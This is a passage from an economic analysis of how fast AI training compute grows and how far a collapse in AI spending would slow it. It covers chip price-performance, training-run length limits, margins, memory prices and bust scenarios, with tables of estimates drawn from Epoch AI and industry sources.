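These data do not separate manufacturing from chip design, but Intel's figures allow a rough guess. If the cost of a transistor had kept falling 15% a year, about the average in Intel's 2015 index, a dollar would have bought 18% more transistors each year. That is about two-fifths of the improvement in AI chips. Most of the rest would have to come from design, for instance from using more of the chip for circuits that multiply matrices, the main operation in training.

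Shorter number formats also raise training compute per dollar. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and 8-bit formats are now in wide use for training at the major labs, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The 1.49 figure mostly excludes this gain, because it multiplies each chip's operations by the length of the numbers. The series in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also excludes it, because it covers only 32-bit numbers. But training compute counts operations regardless of number length, so a lab that moves from 16 to 8 bits can get up to twice as much per dollar. One such move, spread over the six years since 2020, would add 12% a year to compute per dollar and raise the hardware share from 24% to about 29%. Labs can make only a few more such moves, because 8-bit numbers have few bits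 left to cut.

Changes in sellers' margins can raise or lower compute per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which gave buyers 15% more compute per dollar from the same chip. A shift in purchases from Nvidia to Google would also raise the average, because Google's chips enter the data at close to production cost. Such a shift does not explain the trend, because compute per dollar rose 2.8-fold for Nvidia's main chips alone between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, compared with 2.5-fold for all chips.

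The series stops at the end of 2025, and progress per dollar may well have slowed since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) mentions that the hourly rent of AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Memory, whose price has soared, makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost of a chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

### Longer runs and the nine-month limit

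A company can spend more on a training run by using more chips, using more expensive ones, or running them for longer. Epoch AI estimates from 38 models that the length of the largest runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, the value of the chips in use must be growing about 2.5-fold a year.

| Source of growth | Yearly growth factor | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
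| More chips and more expensive chips | 2.5 | 56% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 20% |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49 | 24% |
| All three | 5.2 | 100% |

Epoch AI finds that since 2018 the number of chips used in training has grown 1.69-fold a year, the length of training runs 1.53-fold and speed per chip 1.41-fold. Longer runs therefore account for about a third of the growth in training compute. Speed per chip is a poor proxy for price-performance because faster chips cost more. Adjusted for inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did.

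A lab that rents its chips pays twice as much to train for twice as long, but a company that owns its chips pays only for the extra electricity and loses the chance to use the chips for other work. Tight budgets would therefore not necessarily stop training runs from getting longer.

Competition probably will. Suppose a lab wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If it starts early, it can train for longer, but if it waits, it gets better chips and better algorithms. Sevilla and colleagues show that in the simplest case the best length is one divided by the combined yearly rate of improvement, in logarithms. With algorithms improving threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, Epoch AI's later estimates, this gives:

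length = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

At that length, an extra month lengthens the training run by about 12%, and chips and algorithms also improve by about 12% in a month. A lab that trained for longer than that would lose to a rival that started later with better chips and algorithms.

On current trends, training runs will reach the limit on their length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. Labs could make up the difference with more chips, but growth would then depend even more on spending.

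*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* disputes the model behind the limit. It finds that past runs exceeded only the shortest of the model's limits, and it finds no sign that researchers choose the length of a run the way the model assumes. In a comment on the post, a member of Epoch AI defends the limit as an upper bound and, extrapolating from 90-day runs, expects nine-month runs only by the end of the decade. The defence seems reasonable, since exceeding the limit would put a lab at a disadvantage even if the lab had never calculated it, but the date is very uncertain.

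### One run and the world's supply of chips

The largest training runs have grown much faster than the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, spending on chips must be growing about 1.7-fold. Epoch AI reports similar growth, 70% a year, in capital spending at the largest cloud companies. Spending therefore accounts for only about 56% of the growth in AI computing power sold worldwide.

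The yearly figures vary widely. The next table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates and shows performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Year | Spending on AI chips (billions of 2025 dollars) | Performance per dollar | Growth in capacity bought | Spending's share of that growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 | 0.88 | | |
| 2024 | 120 | 1.09 | 3.8-fold | 85% |
| 2025 | 196 | 2.08 | 3.1-fold | 43% |

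In 2025, when Blackwell became the dominant chip, better chips contributed more to growth than extra spending did. In a separate estimate that counts 8-bit operations, Epoch AI found that new capacity grew 2.7-fold that year. On that estimate, spending accounts for about half of the growth.

The compute used in the largest training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips if runs last longer or use a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Training compute grew fivefold a year over nearly the same period. Longer runs explain a factor of 1.4 a year, so the share of the world's chips used for the largest runs must also have grown, by about 1.55-fold a year. This estimate is rough because it leaves out Google's chips, but it suggests that nearly half of the growth in the largest runs came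 from longer runs and a larger share of chips, neither of which can increase forever.

The labs' total compute shows the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same computing power. OpenAI's capacity grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, or about fourfold a year. The world's compute stock only tripled in 2025.

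Spending on compute has risen nearly as fast, by about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In 2025, however, OpenAI's cloud computing bill rose only 2.4-fold, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026), while its computing capacity more than quadrupled. These growth rates are not strictly comparable, because the bill covers the whole year and the capacity figure is for its last day, but the gap is consistent with the arrival of much better chips.

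The largest AI labs cannot expand their compute faster than the world's supply indefinitely. At the end of 2025, the five labs with the most compute had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, out of perhaps 12 to 16 million in operation worldwide. Epoch AI gives an example in which the top two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's triples. Within five years they would hold about 80%. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply, and sustaining fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year.

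A lab also has much more compute than its largest training run uses. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI. A lab could therefore enlarge its biggest run for a while without new chips by taking compute from experiments or customer service workloads.

### Does premise 4 hold?

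Spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in compute for the largest training runs on the central figures, and 61% on the combination of older figures that gives spending the smallest share. Even if longer runs cost nothing, spending on chips would account for 56% of the growth, or 52% if performance per dollar has improved at the fastest rate in its range.

We can be less sure that the trend still holds. Epoch AI has little data on the training of closed models since early 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that growth in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, paused because labs had run short of chips and found cheaper ways to improve their models.

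The premise is also weaker for capital spending than for spending on training runs. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, but worldwide spending on AI chips has recently grown only about 1.7-fold. Labs have made up much of the difference by running chips for longer and using a larger share of them. A collapse in construction would not immediately stop them from doing either.

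## Whether the precedents apply to AI chips

Premise 3 is that whatever kept unit costs falling in earlier busts would also keep them falling for AI chips. But AI hardware differs from the processors of 2001 and 2009 in several ways, some of which would affect prices more than costs.

### Margins and rents

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. On average, a product that costs $25 to make therefore sells for about $100. If the margin fell to 50%, the same product would sell for about $50, and buyers would get twice as much performance per dollar without any technical progress.

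Nvidia would have a strong reason to cut prices in a bust. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). For the following quarter, the company forecast revenue of $130 billion and a gross margin of 71–72%, which implies production costs of about $37 billion. At that rate, the commitments would cover more than ten quarters of production. Unless Nvidia could cancel or postpone those orders, it would owe the money whether or not it sold the chips. Memory makers that have already paid for a factory are in a similar position, and they usually keep selling.

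Nvidia's bargaining position could also weaken. Neoclouds and other customers besides the largest cloud companies accounted for $47.5 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, almost three times their total a year earlier. If lenders stopped financing the neoclouds, Nvidia would depend more on a few very large customers, two of which, Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips.

Many labs rent their chips, and rents are also far above cost. In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in neocloud transactions and $3.53 in the median advertisement, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A chip rented out around the clock at the lower price brings in $24,000 a year. Buying one in 2025 cost about $26,000, not counting the server, the building or the electricity.

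The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, collected prices for whole data centres, measured by the power they supply:

| Length of contract | Yearly price per megawatt ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 3–6 months (CoreWeave) | about 40 |
| 3 years (IREN) | over 20 |
| 5 years (IREN and Nscale) | 9.7–18.7 |
| *Construction cost, spread over five years* | *8.6–11.4* |

Short-term rents could fall by about 70% and still cover the cost of construction, though not electricity and staff. The much lower price of five-year contracts suggests buyers and sellers expect rents to fall. If they expected rents to halve every year, for example, a fair five-year price would be 39% of the first year's rent. But the companies signed these contracts at different times, so some of the gap may only mean that rents used to be lower.

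Rents for AI chips may already be falling. Late in 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Lower rents help a lab sooner than cheaper chips would, because they also apply to machines already running.

High margins leave room for prices to fall in a bust, which would raise price-performance, possibly by a lot. The gain would be temporary or at most a one-time shift, because margins can only shrink so far.

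### Memory

In August 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory would account for 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expected their total spending to rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. TrendForce gives no formula for the shares, but simple arithmetic shows what they imply if total spending in 2026 is set at 100:

| | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
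|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 47 | 102 | +117% |
| Everything else | 53 | 48 | −9% |
| Total | 100 | 150 | +50% |

"Everything else" covers processors, networks, buildings and power equipment, and presumably Nvidia's profit as well. Spending on all of this seems unlikely to fall in 2027, given that Nvidia has just increased its supply commitments by 40%. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) notes that cloud companies may raise their budgets further or install less memory in each system. The second option could include putting less high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on future AI chips, according to *記憶體合約價飆升 預估明年占主要CSP資本支出比重高達68%* (高, 2026). Either change could make the 68% figure too high.

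The 47% figure is safer because most of the price increases behind it had already happened by August. Contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and were on course to rise about 270% in 2026, a combined sixfold increase over eighteen months.

Epoch AI has a similar-looking figure for a different quantity, memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components. It estimates that this share rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. If the errors in the component estimates all shifted the share in the same direction, the later figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73%. The only memory counted is the HBM attached to the chip, and the costs exclude the chip designer's profit, networking, server processors, storage, power and buildings.

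Epoch AI's estimates imply that the four largest designers of AI chips spent about $32 billion on HBM in 2025, only about 16% of the $196 billion that buyers spent on AI chips that year. HBM cannot explain most of TrendForce's 47%, especially as TrendForce expected HBM4 contract prices to stay flat through 2026. The rest must come mainly from the ordinary DRAM and flash in servers, whose prices have soared.

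Because of these prices, the growth in spending greatly overstates how much more hardware companies are getting. TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM, measured in bits, to grow 27% in 2027. Suppose the cloud companies' memory purchases grow at the same rate. If their total hardware purchases in 2026 are set at 100, then in 2027 they will buy 60 of memory and 48 of everything else at 2026 prices. That is 8% more hardware, while their spending will have risen 50%. Better chips would still increase the computing power they get from that hardware.

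A bust would reverse some of this. Halving the price of memory would let a cloud company buy 31% more of everything with the same money if memory is 47% of its budget, and 52% more if memory is 68%. Memory prices have plenty of room to fall. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, had a gross margin of 87% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026), which means its memory sold for almost eight times what it cost to make.

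The AI chips themselves would gain less. If HBM were 16% of a chip's price, halving the cost of HBM would cut that price by 8%, and only if the designer passed on the saving. Before a bust, the risk is that HBM becomes more expensive. TrendForce expects its contract prices to rise 70–140% in 2027. If they doubled and Nvidia passed on the extra cost dollar for dollar, its chips would cost 16% more, which would cancel about four and a half months of progress at the recent rate. These figures are approximate because HBM has no public spot price, as Stanford explains, so analysts have to estimate it.

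HBM was getting more expensive per gigabyte even before the shortage. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, found that its price per unit of bandwidth, the speed at which it delivers data, also rose by about a third from 2023 to 2025. The price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. Ma and Patterson expect the two prices to keep diverging in the long run because taller HBM stacks are hard to make.

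Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. A bust would do nothing to narrow this gap. The gap may matter less for training than for serving users, where Ma and Patterson consider memory the main bottleneck, because a training run is more often limited by how fast the chip can calculate.

### Who else would pay for the next generation

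In 2001 and 2009, chip makers could count on a broad market for chips in computers, phones and other electronics to pay for new manufacturing processes. If demand from AI largely replaced that market, a collapse in AI spending could stop progress, which the earlier busts did not do.

TSMC, which makes the processors for most AI chips, still has many other customers. Epoch AI estimates that spending on components for AI chips grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Processors and the advanced packaging that joins them to memory accounted for nearly 30% of the 2025 spending, or about $15 billion. TSMC's total revenue in 2025 was about $120 billion, so AI chips brought in roughly an eighth of that.

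That share has probably grown. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110% in the year to October 2026, while TSMC's revenue grew 36% (Cape Fear Advisors, *The Second Contract*, 2026). If TSMC's income from AI chips grew as fast as Nvidia's data-centre revenue, it would now be just under a fifth of TSMC's revenue. The true figure may well be higher, because this estimate leaves out networking chips, server processors and smaller designers of AI chips. AI's share of output on the newest processes must be higher than its share of revenue, because some of TSMC's revenue comes from older processes that AI chips do not use.

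Even a much larger share would leave TSMC better off than the chip industry was in 2001. Suppose AI orders fell by 60%:

| AI's share of TSMC's revenue | Fall in total revenue |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12% |
| 35% | 21% |
| 53% | 32% |

Worldwide chip sales fell 32% in 2001, and the next process generation still arrived, about nine months late. If TSMC's sales to other customers held up, a 60% fall in AI orders would reduce its revenue by 32% only if AI provided more than half of that revenue. Sales to other customers might also fall if the bust came with a general recession. Chip makers tend to cut equipment purchases by more than their sales fall, so TSMC could slow its expansion sharply even if only AI orders fell.

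Memory makers depend more on AI. TrendForce estimates that HBM and server memory modules will take up 51% of all DRAM bits in 2026, although some of those modules go into ordinary servers. If orders for both fell by 60%, almost a third of the industry's output would need new buyers. Phone and PC makers would probably buy some of it, since high prices have forced many of them to economise. Memory makers would also start the bust with record profits, so they could afford to keep developing new processes for a while. A shortage of money would also do less harm than it otherwise might, because the obstacles to denser DRAM are mainly physical.

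The design of AI chips depends most directly on AI spending. Judging from Intel's transistor costs, design and packaging together may account for more than half of recent gains in performance per dollar. But Nvidia earns far more than its research costs. In the October quarter, it had revenue of $115.8 billion and operating expenses, which include research, of $9.2 billion. If revenue fell by 80% and the gross margin dropped to 50%, its gross profit would be $11.6 billion, still enough to cover those expenses. Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter, three times its operating expenses. Intel also bought back shares in 2001 while it kept investing.

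Nvidia's supply commitments are the main weakness in this comparison. If a tenth of them became worthless, the company would lose $39 billion, about as much as a year of operating expenses. Its managers might also see little point in releasing a new chip every year or two if customers had stopped buying. AI chip designers with no other profitable products would be in much greater danger.

Premise 3 therefore looks reasonable for AI processors, whose makers have other customers or large profits to draw on. It is weaker for memory, where progress was already slow. Dependence on AI slows price-performance improvements in a bust, but probably doesn't stop them.

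### How long the hardware lasts

The telecom crash left behind ducts that last for decades, but AI data centres may have a useful life of only three to five years, the economist Shane Greenstein told Transformer. CoreWeave's lenders spread the cost of its chips over six years and assume the chips will be worth nothing after that, Cape Fear Advisors reports.

Obsolescence is one reason for these short lives, and it happens faster when new chips improve faster. If performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year, a new chip offers 4.9 times as much per dollar as one bought four years earlier. At 1.2-fold a year, it offers only 2.1 times as much. A bust that slowed progress would therefore keep existing chips useful for longer.

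H100s bought at the start of 2023 were well over three years old by October 2026, when a year's rent for an H100 came close to its 2025 purchase price. The shortage explains much of this, but the high rent also shows that the chips still work and that customers still want them. In a glut, owners would keep them running as long as the rent covered the running costs. Suppose that an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts and that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Power would then cost 14 cents an hour, about 5% of the October rent. Staff and repairs would add to the running costs, but rents could still fall a very long way before owners switched the chips off.

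Most of the chips would also be young when the bust began. The world's compute stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. If the boom ended after a year like that, most of the stock would stay in use for about three more years, even if chips lasted only four. The glut would be shorter than the one in fibre, but long enough to matter to a lab that survived the crash.

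Loan terms might delay some sales of cheap second-hand chips. Credit agreements bar CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale from selling their AI servers in the ordinary course of business, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Their chips might therefore stay off the market until the companies defaulted or renegotiated their debts, though the companies could still rent them out cheaply.

Greenstein also doubts that anyone could find another use for these data centres. AI chips are inefficient at general computing, and many of the sites are far from users because their owners wanted cheap land and energy. These problems are serious for an investor hoping to recover some money, but they matter much less to an AI lab, which can use the chips for their original purpose and train its models far from its users.

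The economist Carlota Perez argues that AI data centres are production capacity, more like very expensive steel plants than infrastructure such as railways and telecom networks, which gave businesses access to wider markets. Her distinction is a good reason to doubt that an AI bust would leave behind infrastructure comparable to the internet. Computing could still become cheap, though, just as a steel plant sold out of bankruptcy can still produce cheap steel.

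The usual reply to these doubts is that the buildings and power connections last much longer than the chips. Greenstein cites a former printing plant for telephone directories in Chicago that now houses a data centre. He is less hopeful about remote sites in Louisiana, but a site with a large power connection would still suit the next generation of AI chips. The historian Margaret O'Mara expects today's data centres to be worth something to someone in the longer term, even if the original investors lose out.

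If buildings and power equipment made up 30% of the cost of a data centre, a company that took over an empty site for almost nothing could install 1.43 times as much computing capacity per dollar. The saving would last only until the empty sites were full. It might also come late, because owners could keep sites filled with old chips for as long as running them made money.

A glut of leftover hardware therefore makes computing cheaper at first. But labs then rent old chips instead of buying new ones, which leaves chip companies with less money to develop the next generation.

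### Three rates for a bust

The rates below are for the performance per dollar of new AI chips during the first four years of a bust. They exclude cheap rentals and second-hand machines, which could temporarily give a lab considerably more performance per dollar.

| | Yearly improvement | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Middle | 1.4-fold | 3.8-fold |
| High | 1.8-fold | 10.5-fold |

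In the **low** case, a dollar would buy about 1.18 times as much computing power each year if the cost of a transistor kept falling 15% a year but chip design stopped improving. The yearly gain would be similar, 1.22-fold instead of the current 1.49-fold, if each chip generation improved as much as now but took twice as long to arrive. Either outcome would need a deep bust in which sellers also kept their margins high, perhaps because several competitors had failed. This is pessimistic because chips already in development would normally sustain progress for about two years. But progress can slow even in a boom, as it did from 2023 to mid-2024 in Epoch AI's data.

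In the **middle** scenario, progress continues at 1.49-fold a year for two years because the next chips are nearly ready. Research budgets fall by 10% at the start of the bust and then stay flat. Based on the earlier estimate of how long research would last, the first generation developed entirely during the bust would take 2.6 years instead of 2, slowing progress to 1.36-fold a year. Progress averages 1.42-fold a year over the four years. This assumes that a modest fall in margins roughly offsets the rising cost of HBM.

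In the **high** case, technical progress continues at 1.49-fold a year, and Nvidia's gross margin falls from 75% to 50% over the four years. The lower margin halves the price of a chip for a given production cost. This adds 19% a year, so performance per dollar improves nearly 1.8-fold a year. A collapse in memory prices could raise the rate further. The high rate could not last, because once margins stopped falling, performance per dollar would again improve only as fast as the technology.

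Because Nvidia's margin has so much room to fall, the middle rate is more likely to be too low than too high in the first two years of a bust. After that, delayed research would begin to matter, and the rate could easily be too high.

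## What a bust would do to AI training compute

A bust's effect on training compute depends on how far spending falls and how many chips are already running when it does. By late 2026 lenders had become much warier of AI, but the companies building data centres were still spending more than ever.

### Borrowing has fallen, spending has not

In October, TrendForce forecast that nine large cloud companies would spend $957 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). Higher component prices account for part of the increase. Brown (2026), in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, reports an estimate of $10.3 trillion for AI infrastructure investment through 2032, or 3.6% of GDP. For comparison, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the peak of the railway boom at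 2.2% of US GDP and the peak of the internet and telecom boom at 1.1%.

In Parekh's figures, AI debt issuance worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Monthly totals vary widely because a few huge deals dominate them. CFi.CN's *AI债务消化不良 华尔街调整债券发行策略* (2026) reported in August that Nvidia, SpaceX and Amazon had each recently sold $25 billion of bonds. Each of those sales was larger than the September total.

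Some of the drop was deliberate. The three companies' bonds quickly fell below their issue price, banks began spacing out new deals, and Alphabet said it would sell no more bonds in the US that year. But the banks still expected $50–60 billion of new debt from the largest cloud companies after early September, so the September figure probably fell short of their forecasts.

EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports an estimate of $599 billion for AI-related debt issuance in 2026 and a Federal Reserve measure above $680 billion. If issuance stayed 80% below the lower figure for a year, borrowers would have about $480 billion less to spend, half of the nine cloud companies' budget for 2026. The largest companies could replace some of that money from their profits, but neoclouds mostly could not.

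The neoclouds are already showing financial strain. CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed levels in October, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). One bond yielded more than 15%, and its price implied a more than 60% chance that the company would miss its obligations, Parekh notes. *Banks are pulling back* (Mills, 2026) describes financiers who doubt that all this spending can pay off. The research firm Gartner considers $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending at risk of a write-down, according to *AI infrastructure spending* (Dina, 2026). A write-down, in which an owner acknowledges that an asset is worth less than its recorded value, makes it harder for the owner to borrow but doesn't stop the chips from running.

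Forecasts have come down too. Bloomberg Intelligence now expects neoclouds to spend $754.8 billion from 2027 to 2030, about 40% less than its earlier forecast of $1.27 trillion, according to CFi.CN's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). But neoclouds are a small part of total spending. The new forecast averages $189 billion a year, about an eighth of what TrendForce expects the nine cloud companies to spend in 2027. Bloomberg Intelligence also lowered its spending forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by 2%.

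So far, borrowing and expectations have fallen, while spending has kept rising. CoreWeave's shares fell 11% on 30 October after surprise spending signals from Microsoft and Alphabet (Moadel, 2026, *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%*). Two weeks later, companies that rent out AI chips said they had customers lined up for years (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). Even Bloomberg Intelligence's lowered forecast would mean a plateau rather than a bust, with capital spending growing about 40% in 2027 and by a high single-digit percentage in 2028.

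The labs' purchase commitments support much of the borrowing, but they are less secure than they look. SB Energy, a data-centre developer owned mainly by SoftBank, has $430 billion of contracted future revenue, mostly from OpenAI, but needs $174 billion of capital to earn it and has not yet completed a data centre. Anthropic has a $45 billion contract with the neocloud Nscale, but can exit if a large project in West Virginia is delayed. A lab gets no capacity from a site that lenders refuse to finance, and may not have to pay for it. The contract that reassured lenders also loses its value if investors stop funding the lab.

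### The stock after a dot-com-sized cut

A collapse in purchases affects the compute stock gradually, because the chips bought earlier are still there:

*next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + spending × price-performance*

Suppose the capacity added each year has been 2.5 times the previous year's, about the recent growth rate for AI chips. Spending then falls 41% one year and 30% the next, as sales of chip-making equipment did in 2001–02, and stays flat after that. Price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, and owners retire no chips. The table sets both spending and added capacity at 100 in the last year of the boom.

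| Year | Spending | Capacity per dollar | Capacity added | Stock at year end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last boom year | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 167 | 150% |
| Bust, year 1 | 59 | 1.49 | 88 | 255 | 53% |
| Bust, year 2 | 41 | 2.22 | 92 | 346 | 36% |
| Flat, year 3 | 41 | 3.31 | 137 | 483 | 39% |
| Flat, year 4 | 41 | 4.93 | 204 | 686 | 42% |

Spending drops by 59%, but total capacity still more than doubles in two years. Chips bought in the twelve months before the bust make up 60% of total capacity when it begins. Buying 88% as much capacity as in those twelve months therefore adds 53% to the total (0.60 × 0.88).

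This is still a severe slowdown compared with what people had come to expect. If the boom had continued, the stock would have been three times as large after two years and more than nine times as large after four.

If the nine cloud companies spent $1.5 trillion in 2027 and then cut their budgets by 59%, they would still spend about $620 billion a year. That is more than the roughly $465 billion they spent in 2025, according to TrendForce, when the industry already considered itself in a boom.

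### Slower hardware progress, retirements and flat spending

The next table repeats the exercise with other assumptions, including the low, middle and high rates of price-performance from the previous section. In the rows with a four-year life, owners scrap each chip four years after buying it.

| Scenario | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Stock after four years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
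| Boom continues | 150% | 150% | 150% | 150% | 39 |
| Spending stays at its peak, 1.49-fold | 89% | 70% | 62% | 57% | 8.2 |
| Bust, 1.8-fold | 64% | 49% | 59% | 67% | 6.5 |
| Bust, 1.49-fold | 53% | 36% | 39% | 42% | 4.1 |
| Bust, 1.4-fold | 50% | 32% | 34% | 36% | 3.6 |
| Bust, 1.49-fold, four-year life | 50% | 31% | 30% | 25% | 3.2 |
| Bust, 1.2-fold | 42% | 25% | 24% | 23% | 2.7 |
| Bust, 1.2-fold, four-year life | 40% | 19% | 12% | −5% | 1.8 |

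The assumptions about hardware make little difference in the first year. Growth falls from 150% to between 40% and 64% in every version of the bust, because most of the stock is new and most of the change comes from spending. The assumptions matter more by the fourth year, when the stock is more than twice as large with 1.8-fold hardware improvement as with 1.2-fold.

Retirements also reduce the stock most in the later years, because most chips are young when a boom ends. The chips from the last boom year, by far the largest batch, all retire in the fourth year. If price-performance has improved only 1.2-fold a year, purchases are too small to replace them and the stock shrinks. Assuming both slow progress and retirement on this schedule is probably too pessimistic, because slower progress gives owners a reason to keep old chips running.

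Even if spending only stops growing, growth in the stock falls from 150% to 89% in one year, then declines gradually towards 49%, the rate at which hardware improves. Nesov considered a similar case. He estimated that the largest training systems were growing about 3.55-fold a year, and that with flat funding they would grow only 1.4-fold a year, or 3.7 times more slowly. At that pace, matching the 2,000-fold growth he projected for 2022–2028 would take another 22 years.

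Nesov's slowdown is sharper than the one in the table because he compares training systems that a lab buys new for a fixed sum. The size of such a system depends only on that year's budget and prices. A lab that can also use its older machines slows down more gradually.

### Orders, construction and delay

As in the telecom crash, contracts already signed could keep spending up for a while. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long a lab has to wait for computing capacity, depending on how much it wants:

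| Investment in compute | What the lab is waiting for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of purchased chips | half a year |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre and its power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

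If existing orders kept spending at its peak for one year before it fell by 41% and then 30%, the stock of compute would grow 89%, then 41%, then 31%. The slowdown would start about a year later than if spending fell immediately, and from a higher level.

This cushion is smaller than the backlog of planned projects suggests. Parekh cites figures from the data firm RegLayer showing that at least 47 large data-centre projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. The brokerage Bernstein considers only about 35% of the US pipeline credible. Sites with chips on order and power connected will probably open, but those that still need a loan may never open.

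Todd thinks AI shares could crash without investment falling much. He sees another benefit in the delay between a cut in spending and a fall in the supply of computing, because advances in AI might persuade investors to return in the meantime. But he agrees that a large, prolonged fall in compute investment would make AI capabilities advance much more slowly for as long as it lasted.

Epoch AI expects lead times to slow growth even without a bust. Investors seldom risk a thousandfold expansion at once, preferring to pay for one stage and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, so these decisions come further apart. By this reasoning, a lab on course to own a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030 would get there around 2035 instead.

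That estimate is rough. Going from OpenAI's $15 billion of computing in 2025 to a trillion dollars takes fewer than two tenfold steps, which add only about two years to the wait for a single project. The five-year delay holds only if the extra waits add up from one stage to the next. Lead times can also shrink, as when Elon Musk's xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the typical one to two years. Epoch AI considers it plausible that the effect is half as large as its central estimate.

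After a bust, the same lead times would slow the recovery. A lab could rent idle chips immediately, but once those were all rented, it would have to wait for construction to restart. It would not need to wait for new chip factories at first, because the ones built for the boom would still exist.

### From the stock to the largest training run

If a lab kept the same share of the world's chips and used them in the same way, its largest training run would grow as fast as the world's stock of them, by 53% and 36% in the main scenario. The largest runs have been growing fivefold a year. To keep up that pace, the lab would have to use a larger share of the world's chips for the run or train for longer.

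Epoch AI thinks labs could keep up fivefold growth for one or two years after growth in their total compute slows, by moving chips from other work into training. In a bust as deep as the one above, that looks possible for one year but not two. A lab's largest run would need 3.3 times its initial share of the world's computing in the first year (5 ÷ 1.53) and 12 times by the second. Whitfill and colleagues assume that final training takes about a tenth of a lab's research compute, so even a lab that stopped all its experiments could enlarge the run only tenfold.

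Longer training runs would help a little. The longest worthwhile run is now about nine months, but that limit rises when chips and algorithms improve more slowly. If algorithms improved only twofold a year and price-performance 1.2-fold, the limit would be about 14 months, which would allow a one-time increase of 60% in training compute.

Shifting chips from customers to training is harder for a lab that has lost its investors, because customers are then its main source of money. Suppose a lab spends 100 on computing, half for customers and half for research. After salaries and other costs, its revenue can pay for 70 of this, and investors cover the other 30. If the investors stop and the lab protects the half that earns money, a 30% cut in total compute reduces research compute by 60%, from 50 to 20.

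Cheaper capacity could more than reverse this. If rents halved, the same lab could serve its customers for 25 and spend the remaining 45 on research. At half price, that would buy 80% more research compute than the lab had before the bust. The gain would be smaller if competing labs passed the saving on to customers, which would lower every lab's revenue. A lab that had signed long contracts during the boom would have to keep paying the old rents or break the contracts.

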